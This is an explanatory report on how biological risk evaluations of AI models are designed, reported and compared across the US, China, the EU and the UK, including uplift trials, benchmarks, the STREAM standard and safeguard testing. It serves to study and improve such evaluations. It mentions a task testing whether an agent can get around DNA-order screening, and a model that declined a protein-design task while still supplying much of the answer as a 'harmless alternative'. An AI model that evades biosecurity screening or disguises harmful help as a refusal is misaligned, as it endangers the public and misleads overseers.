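# Coordinating biological evaluations of AI across the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

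## What biological evaluations of AI measure and who runs them

A biological evaluation of an AI system tests whether the system could help someone cause harm with a pathogen or toxin. Companies run these tests before they release a model, government institutes run them to make their own assessment of the danger, and independent groups design some of the tests that the others use. The practice developed in parallel in the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, and many of the evaluators have had little technical contact with one another. They use different methods and often different terms, so a regulator or company in one place can do little with a finding from another. Several efforts to align the evaluations are under way, and how much they can achieve depends first on what the tests measure.

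The tests cover two kinds of AI model. General-purpose models, chiefly large language models (LLMs) such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, learn from all sorts of text and images, and can explain a laboratory method or suggest why an experiment failed. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, defines the second kind, biological AI models, as models "trained on or capable of meaningfully manipulating substantial quantities of biological data". For example, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute trained models on large collections of DNA and used them to design whole genomes for a virus that infects bacteria and cannot infect people. The team built 285 of the designs, and 16 worked, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI is already changing biology and medicine, but guardrails are necessary*.

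The two kinds also work together. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that LLM agents (language models that use software to carry out a series of actions) can complete the first steps of operating a biological tool, which could reduce the expertise a person needs to use one.

### Four things an evaluation can examine

An evaluator may test a model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or the people who use the AI. This distinction comes from *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, a prospectus from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. NTI launched the working group in August 2026 with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing.

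Testing a model usually means giving it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. One widely used benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. A high score is evidence that the model can do tasks of that type, but a low score helps to rule out an ability only if the test was sensitive to that ability and the evaluators worked hard enough to bring out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation.

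People use an AI model as part of a system that includes its instructions, settings, tools and safeguards. Changing any of these can change a score even if the model stays the same, so a result applies to the configuration tested and may not hold for another.

In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to get harmful help from a model despite its controls, such as trained refusals or classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers). A pass means that those controls held against those attempts in that set-up. The model itself may still be able to give harmful help. This matters most when the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), because users can then remove some safeguards.

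In an uplift study, some participants get access to AI, others do not, and all attempt the same task. The uplift is the difference in performance between the groups. This kind of study comes closest to answering the question that worries governments, but its result depends on who the participants were, what they had to do, what else they could consult, and whether there were enough of them to detect a meaningful difference.

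These evaluations do not measure biological risk directly. To infer risk from a test result, an evaluator needs a threat model, which states who might cause harm, in what setting and by what steps. The evaluator also needs evidence that the tested ability removes or eases a step that would otherwise have stopped that person, or makes the harm worse. A chatbot that recalls virology facts well may be of little help to an attacker who lacks materials, a laboratory and practical skills, while a system that can diagnose failed experiments might help more.

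Different threat models require different tests. In a podcast from RAND (2026), an American research organisation, the biologist Steph Guerra distinguished three concerns: that AI lowers the barriers to acquiring a biological weapon, that it helps someone get around controls on materials, and that it helps design agents not found in nature. The virology benchmark helps assess the first concern but provides almost no evidence about the third. Pannu and colleagues noted that developers and policymakers had not broadly agreed on which of these risks most deserve attention, and that the few published studies were based on different assumptions about the threat. They proposed starting with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

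Even with an agreed threat model, estimating how much uplift in the laboratory raises the risk of an outbreak is a matter of judgement. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters linked a hypothetical fivefold uplift in the laboratory to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That link is the forecasters' opinion, which a laboratory trial could not have established.

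### A trial in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 2025, Active Site gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience access to a working laboratory for eight weeks. The threat model was a novice without a teacher who wants to make a virus from its known genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with the internet and the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. Everyone had safety training and four hours of instruction on using LLMs. Participants then received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers,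 so the trial did not test those safeguards.

The team's preregistered main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%).

There was no sign of uplift on the main measure, but the result was not very informative because hardly anyone finished. The team had planned on success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rates, a true doubling of the odds of success would have been statistically significant only about 36% of the time.

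The researchers then pooled all five tasks in the study (the core three, a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA) in a statistical model. They added this post-hoc analysis because the planned comparison had turned out too weak. The model estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase, and a modest benefit is the most likely reading. Other results also suggest a benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet-only group reached the step, and the AI group finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner.

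### Why the models did so much better on paper

Written tests from the same period give a very different impression. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based problems as novices with only the internet. Novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. The effect is large, even though the comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, who generally had ample time while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes a question.

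The models in the two studies overlap (novices in both could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4), so the gap must come mostly from the tasks and the people. A benchmark question is already well described in an expert's vocabulary, whereas a beginner at a bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and judge whether the reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues think many novices could not do this. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, heavier users did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM.

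Some of a model's ability is lost when people use it, even on tests that involve no laboratory work. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that experts averaged 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with LLMs averaged 28%, and the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%. These models are newer than the ones the novices used, so the comparison is not exact, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models alone often outscored the people using them.

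These results don't contradict the trial. They measure what a model, or a person using it, can answer, while the trial measured what untrained people could do by hand in eight weeks. A model can be very good at answering questions and still make little difference to an untrained person's hands-on work.

Researchers still dispute why the help fell short, and the answer affects how much newer models are likely to help. If the obstacle was tacit knowledge, which comes only with practice, better chatbots might not make much difference. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks and found that another cause was the models' frequent bad advice. In the DNA-assembly task, the original analysis counted 56 members of the AI group as having requested the right materials. Many of them had requested a mix of right and wrong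 DNA fragments, and only 29 went on to use a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, which suggests that the manual work was less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed at the bench anyway. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

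*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Both pieces come from SecureBio, the non-profit that built the virology benchmark, though the reanalysis was joint work with RAND. Neither can replace a second trial, but the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the first. The trial is good evidence about what novices could do with the AI of mid-2025, but rather poor evidence about what they could do with the AI of late 2026. It did not include trained biologists, so it provides no evidence about them.

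Benchmark designers are trying to improve construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced 100 tasks built on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that the tasks use raw data because charts and images selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

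### The models that almost nobody tests

All the results above concern LLMs. Evaluations of biological AI models are rare, so there is far less to coordinate. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, compiled a database of 1,196 AI models in biology, including frontier LLMs, released since about September 2024. Only 2.3% report any risk-related evaluation, and 68% of those are frontier LLMs, which leaves about nine other models out of more than a thousand. Evo 2, an Arc Institute model trained on genomes, is one of the exceptions.

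The exact figure is somewhat uncertain because Epoch AI extracted most of the entries with the help of language models, and tests that developers ran but never wrote up would not appear. There is little doubt about the general picture, since Pannu and colleagues, writing in early 2025, knew of no published third-party biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. Universities produce most of these models, whereas a few companies with safety staff produce the leading LLMs.

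### Who runs the tests, and what for

Evaluation results inform decisions about whether to release a model, what safeguards to put on it, who may use it and what to monitor afterwards. For some years benchmarks made the release decision fairly easy, because developers could argue that models that did worse than experts added little danger. A member of the Active Site trial's team, writing for METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that this argument stopped working once models outperformed the experts. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards as a precaution because they could no longer rule out that their models would help a novice.

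Trials could answer more questions, but they are slow. Four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. The METR article therefore proposes running a trial perhaps twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers use in between.

The bodies that do this work differ a good deal from place to place:

- In the United States the developers run large numbers of biosecurity tests themselves, as the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins University noted in 2025, alongside the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and independent groups such as SecureBio, RAND, Scale AI and Active Site.
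- In the United Kingdom the main evaluator is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, calls the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating cutting-edge models.
- In the European Union the AI Office supervises the most capable general-purpose models under the AI Act, so evaluation findings there can bear on the enforcement of a law.
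- In China Concordia AI provides a link to evaluators abroad through the group it convenes with NTI, whose participants include Chinese organisations that develop or run biological evaluations but whose membership list is not public.

Coordination among bodies like these can mean three things, of which the least demanding is agreeing on shared terms. Hong and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both measured the "uplift" of "novices", but they used both words differently. Hong and colleagues' figure of 1.42 is a ratio of success rates at a laboratory bench, while Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 is a ratio of accuracy on written and computer-based problems. Hong and colleagues admitted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, while Zhang and colleagues relied on self-reported background and included some people who had tested language models before.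 The two figures are therefore not estimates of the same quantity.

Shared reporting goes further, with evaluators agreeing to publish the same details about what they tested and how, including whether the safety classifiers were on. Outsiders can then tell whether two results are comparable, but shared reporting does not make them comparable, since two fully documented tests may still measure different abilities.

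The most demanding form is reliance, where a government or company acts on someone else's result without repeating the test. To do this, it must trust the other party's competence and honesty, and believe that the system tested is the one it is making a decision about. The NTI and Concordia AI group plans to develop common terms and a reporting template, but it will not certify anyone's evaluations.

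## Why scores for the same model differ, and a standard for reporting them

In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model, o3, and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot virology experiments. SecureBio, which built the test, also ran both models and found a clear improvement, from 35% for o1 to 44% for o3.

Most of the discrepancy probably comes from the answer format. OpenAI had the models choose a single correct answer from a list, while SecureBio had them identify every correct answer, which is much harder. A model that recognises one right answer but is unsure about the others can pass the first version and fail the second. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that both models may have hit the ceiling of the easier version, which would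 hide any difference between them. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole discrepancy.

Neither organisation did anything wrong. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. But anyone who relied on the 59% figures would have missed real progress in an ability that matters for biological misuse.

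### Four choices that can change a conclusion

Answer format affects many tests besides this one. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), who propose a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that multiple-choice questions can contain accidental clues, and that a model's score on them may poorly predict how it does on open questions. Open questions aren't always harder, though. Some test designers have found that models make up for thin knowledge with good writing. Open answers also need a grader, and an AI grader may favour answers from its own model family.

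Elicitation can matter just as much. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research in which step-by-step prompting, training to use tools, or software that lets a model act as an agent could each raise a model's score enough to rival that of a significantly larger model.

Small differences in set-up can be hard to trace even when one evaluator runs all the tests. SecureBio's World Class Bio benchmark has 96 open questions about biology that only a handful of specialists know. In April 2026 SecureBio gave a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 53.2%. A few months later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gave the next model 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies a score of roughly 59% for the older model. A later version of GPT-5.5, different software around it or a different treatment of refusals could each account for the change. The gain between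 the two models is about fifteen points using the first GPT-5.5 score and about nine using the second.

Safeguards also affect scores, because they can make a model refuse questions. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% and refused no questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions but did better on the ones it answered. GPT-5.5 scores higher if refusals count as wrong answers, and Claude Opus 4 scores higher if the evaluator leaves them out. Leaving them out can also skew the comparison, because the questions a model agrees to answer may be easier than the ones it refuses.

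GPT-5.6 Sol is a starker example. One of SecureBio's tasks tests whether an agent can get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version OpenAI intended to launch refused the task outright, while a variant that does not refuse requests got the highest score SecureBio had recorded. An evaluator with access only to the first version would have learned that the safeguards worked on this task, but not how capable the model was at it.

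Refusals are also hard to count. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a protein-design task and then supplied much of the answer, presented as a harmless alternative. On one task it declined in every run and still earned points. Evaluators learn most by testing a model both with and without safeguards, because removing them doesn't always reveal its full ability. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of OpenAI's tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them.

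The last choice is what to compare the model with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared it only with other Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. Reed and colleagues compared the same model scores with published scores for human experts, and the result was much more worrying. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on three more.

Their comparison is also flawed, as they acknowledge, because Gemini took the single-answer version of the virology test while the experts had taken the harder one. The gap between their scores is therefore partly due to the difference in versions. Another problem is that experts often answer only some of the questions. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 outperformed all but one of the experts on World Class Bio, and that this expert had answered just two questions.

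### The companies' attempt at common terms

In December 2024 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading AI developers, published a taxonomy that classifies biological evaluations by method and by domain. The taxonomy drew on experts from inside and outside the Forum's member companies.

The three methods are benchmarks, controlled studies (such as Active Site's laboratory trial) and red-team exercises. In a red-team exercise, people probe a model, often by simulating an attack, and change their approach in response to what it does.

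The Forum's four domains describe what the evaluator is trying to find out:

- whether the model knows general biological facts and concepts;
- whether it can do the reasoning that research requires, such as reviewing literature or interpreting figures;
- whether it has the detailed knowledge needed for a particular step towards a biological weapon, from the first idea to release and amplifying the effects;
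- whether it can carry out such steps by itself.

Safeguard evaluations apply across these domains, and developers usually run the other tests before adding safeguards. The word "benchmark" is ambiguous on its own because the Forum uses it both for tests of ability and for tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

The taxonomy makes it easier to avoid crude mistakes, such as treating a score on written questions as the result of a laboratory trial, but it is too coarse to explain the virology scores. OpenAI and SecureBio used the same method in the same domain, so both versions of the test would get the same labels. A reader needs details that the taxonomy does not cover to understand why one version produced a tie and the other a nine-point gap.

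### What STREAM requires

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is an attempt to specify those details. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and GovAI, a British AI governance research organisation. They drafted it from a checklist that one of them had used to analyse company reports, then revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. None of the authors works at a Chinese institution, and two work for SecureBio, whose benchmarks the standard covers.

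Version 1 applies to chemical and biological benchmarks and has 28 criteria in six categories.

| Category | Number of criteria | What readers should be able to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which ability and threat model the test addresses, what scores would be evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and what a typical question looks like |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were and in what format, whether the developer changed the designer's method, and how the grading worked |
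| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the evaluators tested, which safeguards were on, and what prompts, tools and computing limits they used |
| Model performance | 3 | The main scores, their statistical uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Who the human participants were, how well they did, and how their test differed from the model's |
| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, and how long reviewers had before release |

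Some criteria apply only to certain tests. For example, a report on a multiple-choice benchmark doesn't need to explain how graders marked written answers. For each criterion that applies, a report gets one point if it meets the full requirement, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and zero otherwise.

Under the standard, a report must give the number and qualifications of its human participants, not just call them "experts", and for full credit it must also explain how the evaluators recruited them. A company that changes an outside designer's method must disclose and justify the change. OpenAI had already done this well in the o3 report for another benchmark, ProtocolQA, where it replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones and explained the change.

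All of this information has to appear in the model report itself, even if the benchmark's designers published it elsewhere, so that readers don't have to piece the evidence together from several documents. If publishing the details would be dangerous, a company can still get credit by showing them to an independent body that confirms having seen them.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to limit how much the standard relies on personal judgement. Before finalising it, they had five people use it to score two recent model reports, and clarified the wording in response.

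STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could run a badly designed test, describe it in full and get top marks. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using a STREAM score to decide whether a model is safe. They also do not consider the criteria sufficient for uplift studies or red-team exercises, whose designs need further explanation.

### What three companies left out

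Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports published between April and June 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them usually scored each benchmark separately, though only one did the first scoring of the Gemini report, and all three then met to settle disagreements. Before finalising their assessments, they sent them to the companies and considered any objections.

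OpenAI's account of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, but its account of a set of long-form questions about biological risk met only 8 of 22. For their best-documented benchmarks, Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

Much of this missing information would be easy to add, because one company often published what another left out. For example, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for its virology scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores that Google DeepMind omitted. Sixteen criteria were each met at least partly by at least one of the three companies, and eight of those were met in full.

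No report met the other seven. Reed and colleagues name three of them:

- an example question from the benchmark;
- a full description of elicitation;
- a statement of what results would have led the company to a different conclusion about the model's abilities.

Their totals are a little confusing because they count 23 criteria, the number in STREAM's first five categories, yet the requirement to say what would have changed the conclusion belongs to the sixth. This affects the exact proportion of criteria met, but hardly changes the overall finding.

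The missing example questions matter most for private tests. Anthropic's report covered 33 questions on biological weapons that outsiders could not see, and without an example, readers couldn't tell whether they called for simple facts or for planning and reasoning. Companies may worry that an example would help an attacker or end up in a model's training data. Reed and colleagues reply that a company can black out the dangerous parts, as OpenAI did in 2024, and that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test.

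The third omission makes it hard to judge whether a safety conclusion was ever in doubt. Anthropic published thresholds for individual benchmarks but did not explain how the results together could have led to a higher risk rating. Reed and colleagues don't think companies must bind themselves to a formula, and would accept an indicative list, published in advance, of evidence that would signal more risk than expected.

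These three reports were among the most detailed at the time, so the industry as a whole was probably doing worse. But all three came out before STREAM, so the companies could hardly have followed it.

### Has reporting improved since?

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with the 2026 system cards, so any answer is tentative. One encouraging example is SecureBio's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5, which gives the dates of access, the number of runs and the refusal rates, states that OpenAI's biological content filters were off, and compares the scores with those of experts. The reports of spring 2025 often lacked these details, although SecureBio is an outside evaluator rather than the developer.

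OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also follows some good reporting practices. For a test of resistance to adversarial prompts, some of them biological, OpenAI gives confidence intervals and explains that it tested the model without the extra safeguards used in production. It also discloses that half of the prompts came from an attacking model whose output OpenAI had not used in training. This is a safeguard test, so it is outside STREAM's scope, but readers need the same sort of information to interpret it.

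The card also shows how quickly scores go out of date. OpenAI warns that safety scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets have changed. Less than three weeks after publishing the card, it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark that it had misconfigured. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these things. But if readers cannot safely compare two cards from one company, comparing cards from two companies in different countries will be even harder.

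The evidence on adoption is not very encouraging. Version 1 of STREAM was meant as a starting point, but no revised version seems to have followed. SecureBio, two of whose staff helped write STREAM, bases its own practices on a different standard, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, list STREAM among more than a dozen earlier tools for documenting evaluations, and observe that most such formats have remained proposals. They blame the work involved, because evaluators must fill in forms by hand that duplicate what already goes into a system card. Their alternative collects published information automatically.

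Reuel and colleagues also examined about 102,000 published results from all areas of AI. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them, and that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The study was not specific to biology, and benchmarks with scores from several organisations may be unusual, but the findings suggest that the virology discrepancy was not exceptional.

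Reed and colleagues chose three American companies, partly because the companies had voluntarily committed to testing for chemical and biological risks. Chinese developers therefore have no 2025 baseline scores on the same scale.

### Tests that leading models have outgrown

Good reporting is of limited use if a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the best models. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found signs of saturation on several biology tests when o3 was among the leading models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the benchmarks with clear public documentation had all saturated quickly, while developers disclosed too little about most other evaluations for outsiders to judge them.

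A benchmark can saturate with scores far below 100%. McCaslin and colleagues point to biology benchmarks where this happened, which suggests errors in the questions or answers. An overall percentage can also hide progress. Suppose every leading model solves the same 80 questions on a 100-question test, and a new model solves 10 of the remaining 20 where its predecessor solved five. The score rises from 85% to 90%, although the new model has solved twice as many of the questions that still separate the leading models.

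Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study published in August, tackled this problem by analysing the tasks within benchmarks. They used item response theory, a technique from educational testing. As *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* explains, it estimates the ability of each test-taker together with the difficulty and informativeness of each question. In a common version, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

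P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The information that the question provides about the model's ability is a²P(1 − P), which is greatest at that point. A question that a model has a 98% chance of getting right provides only about a thirteenth as much information as one with even odds.

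Ellison and colleagues found that many of the tasks in dual-use biology benchmarks are no longer informative, but that a set of harder tasks still distinguishes between models. Recent gains were concentrated among difficult tasks that are thought to be relevant to real-world risks, though that connection remains theoretical. Models can therefore keep improving after a benchmark's overall score saturates, and evaluators can still use its harder tasks.

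The technique could also make cooperation easier. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied it to 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and could predict performance using only 1–3% of the questions. If this also held for biology, two evaluators might be able to compare their results after exchanging a small part of a test. However, the most informative questions would tend to be hard, and evaluators may be least willing to share those.

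Reports would also need to define saturation. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated once the three strongest reference models all answer it correctly on the first attempt, even if weaker models fail. When the researchers required more models to succeed, the advantage of the evaluation method they were testing shrank. Two evaluators who call a benchmark "saturated" may therefore be using different thresholds.

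### Comparing safeguards

As models outscore experts, developers rely more on safeguards to justify a release, but there is even less agreement on what to report about safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies test safeguards on shared benchmarks and break down the results by type of biological risk. It also recommends reporting how often the safeguards block harmless requests, how easily someone can bypass them, and how capable the model is once they are bypassed.

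GovAI wants separate results for each major way of offering a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers. For example, SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards when OpenAI had released the model only to a limited set of trusted organisations. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts and properly answered 99% of safe ones, whereas the best performers on this benchmark refuse more than 90% of the high-risk prompts. A version for the general public might have stricter controls, so the 66% figure may not apply to it.

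Comparisons over time have the same problem. In its April report, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4. It could not conclude that GPT-5.5's safeguards were weaker, because OpenAI's safety classifiers were on for the GPT-5.4 test and deliberately switched off for GPT-5.5.

GovAI also recommends that companies specify how safeguards must strengthen as a model becomes more helpful to attackers, and reassess those safeguards when new weaknesses are found. It recommends special access for vetted scientists, with extra oversight if a company relaxes the model's restrictions for them.

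GovAI also sketches a way to combine the results into "safeguard levels" that indicate whether a deployment is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. A regulator would find a single level much easier to use than a long technical report. But GovAI acknowledges that today's tests focus on the model's own safeguards and do not cover every other layer, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Until good tests exist for those layers, a combined level would depend partly on judgement and could look more precise than it is.

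### When fully reported tests still cannot be compared

If OpenAI and SecureBio had each published every detail that STREAM requires about their virology tests, a reader would know why the scores differed but still could not convert one set into the other. The two models scored the same on the single-answer version and nine points apart on the harder one, so no formula could derive the harder version's scores from the single-answer scores.

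Two models with equal scores on the same test may differ in how dangerous they are. In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that fails 75% of a benchmark's questions on tacit knowledge. If the 25% it gets right add up to fairly complete instructions for one weapons-related task, the low score understates the risk. Another model could get the same score by knowing scattered facts that are of little use together. Ackerman and colleagues therefore propose building benchmarks from the tasks an attacker must complete, including practical ones such as choosing a target, and allowing for attackers with different levels of skill. Their pilot covers only bacterial threats.

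Researchers can use statistics to check whether two tests measure the same ability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) collected results from 56 benchmarks, though not specifically ones about biological misuse. It first checked whether pairs of benchmarks ranked AI models in a similar order. For 37 benchmarks with suitable data, it then used individual answers to compare two statistical models, one that assumed a single ability behind both tests and another that assumed a separate ability for each. If the second predicts unseen answers better, the tests probably measure somewhat different things.

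The two checks gave conflicting results for three pairs of benchmarks. The overall scores were correlated, but assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.030 to 0.063 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those gains are modest, though well above the average for pairs that combine a safety benchmark with a capability benchmark. Two institutes whose biology tests rank the leading models in the same order therefore cannot assume that they are measuring the same ability.

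To find out, they would have to run many of the same models on both tests and compare the answers question by question. They would also need some evidence from practical work that either test predicts what people can do with a model's help. Existing guidance covers much less than this. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that leaves out the interpretation of results, as well as safeguard tests and evaluations of agents. Evaluators in the four jurisdictions could use the reporting template planned by NTI and Concordia AI to identify which of their tests are similar enough to be worth comparing in this way, but they would still have to do the comparison.

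## The working group of American, Chinese, European and British evaluators

The working group that NTI and Concordia AI launched in August 2026 is the only current effort intended to bring together evaluators from all four jurisdictions. It belongs to the AIxBio Global Forum, an international group of experts. ("AIxBio" means the overlap between AI and the life sciences.) NTI recommended such a forum in a 2023 report and began planning it in January 2024. At that stage, NTI pointed out that no international body was coordinating work on risks from AIxBio, and one of its first aims for the forum was to establish best practice for evaluating AI models.

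Chinese experts took part from the first full meeting, held online in April 2024. According to NTI, the 25 or more participants included representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. One participant said that countries would have to invest to get the benefits of AI, "but the risks will come for free".

NTI then had to decide what kind of organisation the forum should be. Its 2024 white paper, *AIxBio Global Forum Structure and Goals*, compares several models, including the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency with 193 member countries. The agency's standards carry a lot of authority but take about two years to develop, which NTI thought too slow for AI. NTI also doubted that governments would agree on a new UN body in the political climate of the time. It recommended starting with an independent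 forum and temporary working groups, which can begin quickly but cannot oblige anyone to follow their advice.

The first two working groups met in autumn 2024. One dealt with safeguards for biological design tools, the other with horizon scanning, risk assessment and evaluations. Teran, a consultant to NTI, wrote that the second group saw a need for standardised ways of evaluating models, especially third-party evaluation, but its most visible work since then has been reviewing drafts of NTI's Horizon Scans, which survey recent advances in AI and biology. The Forum's other public work has been broader still. NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks* announced a 2025 statement in which more than 35 experts called for action to prevent misuse.

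None of this required evaluators to examine one another's methods. The new group is for the people who design and run the tests, and NTI presents it as a complement to the earlier group.

### What each convenor does

Prospective members contact NTI, which arranges a short call about their current work and judges whether they would fit. Concordia AI co-convenes the group, though the two organisations have not published how they divide the work. Concordia AI's most obvious contribution is its contacts among Chinese evaluators, and it also tests models itself. The partners already knew each other, since NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists Brian Tse of Concordia AI as a Forum member.

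SecureBio, which provides technical input to the working group, already works for public authorities in the United States and the EU. In February SecureBio (2026) announced that the EU's AI Office had chosen it, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, to develop evaluations of biological threats in support of the AI Act. It had earlier won a similar contract from CAISI in the United States. SecureBio should therefore be quick to notice where American and European practice differ. It also has a stake in the outcome, because the working group plans to assess published tests and SecureBio built some of the best known. NTI has not explained how the working group will handle that.

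### What the group plans to study

The work on comparability starts from NTI's definition of an evaluation result as the performance of a particular system under a particular procedure. The procedure covers the tasks, the evaluators' access, their resources for elicitation, the scoring and the baseline. A change to the system or the procedure can alter the score.

NTI gives the example of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does on a problem before it answers. Choosing "high" instead of "max" can affect the score, and evaluators do not always report which they chose. Suppose a British evaluator gets 60% from a model on "max", and a Chinese evaluator gets 52% from the same model on "high". If neither reports the setting, a reader may well conclude that the developer changed the model between the two tests, or that one evaluator made a mistake. Reporting both settings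 would give the reader a plausible explanation, but one evaluator would have to repeat the test at the other's setting to find out how much of the gap it accounts for.

The group wants to work out which features of a test evaluators must hold constant, and which may vary as long as they report and account for the difference. The conflicting virology scores from OpenAI and SecureBio showed that the answer format has to stay constant. Where published evidence cannot support a comparison, the group plans to say so and describe the study needed.

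Even comparable scores may measure danger poorly, so the group also plans to match tests to threat models that are already public. It will consider tasks such as scientific reasoning, troubleshooting and the use of biological AI models. It will separate cases where AI lowers barriers for people with little expertise from cases where it extends what experts can do.

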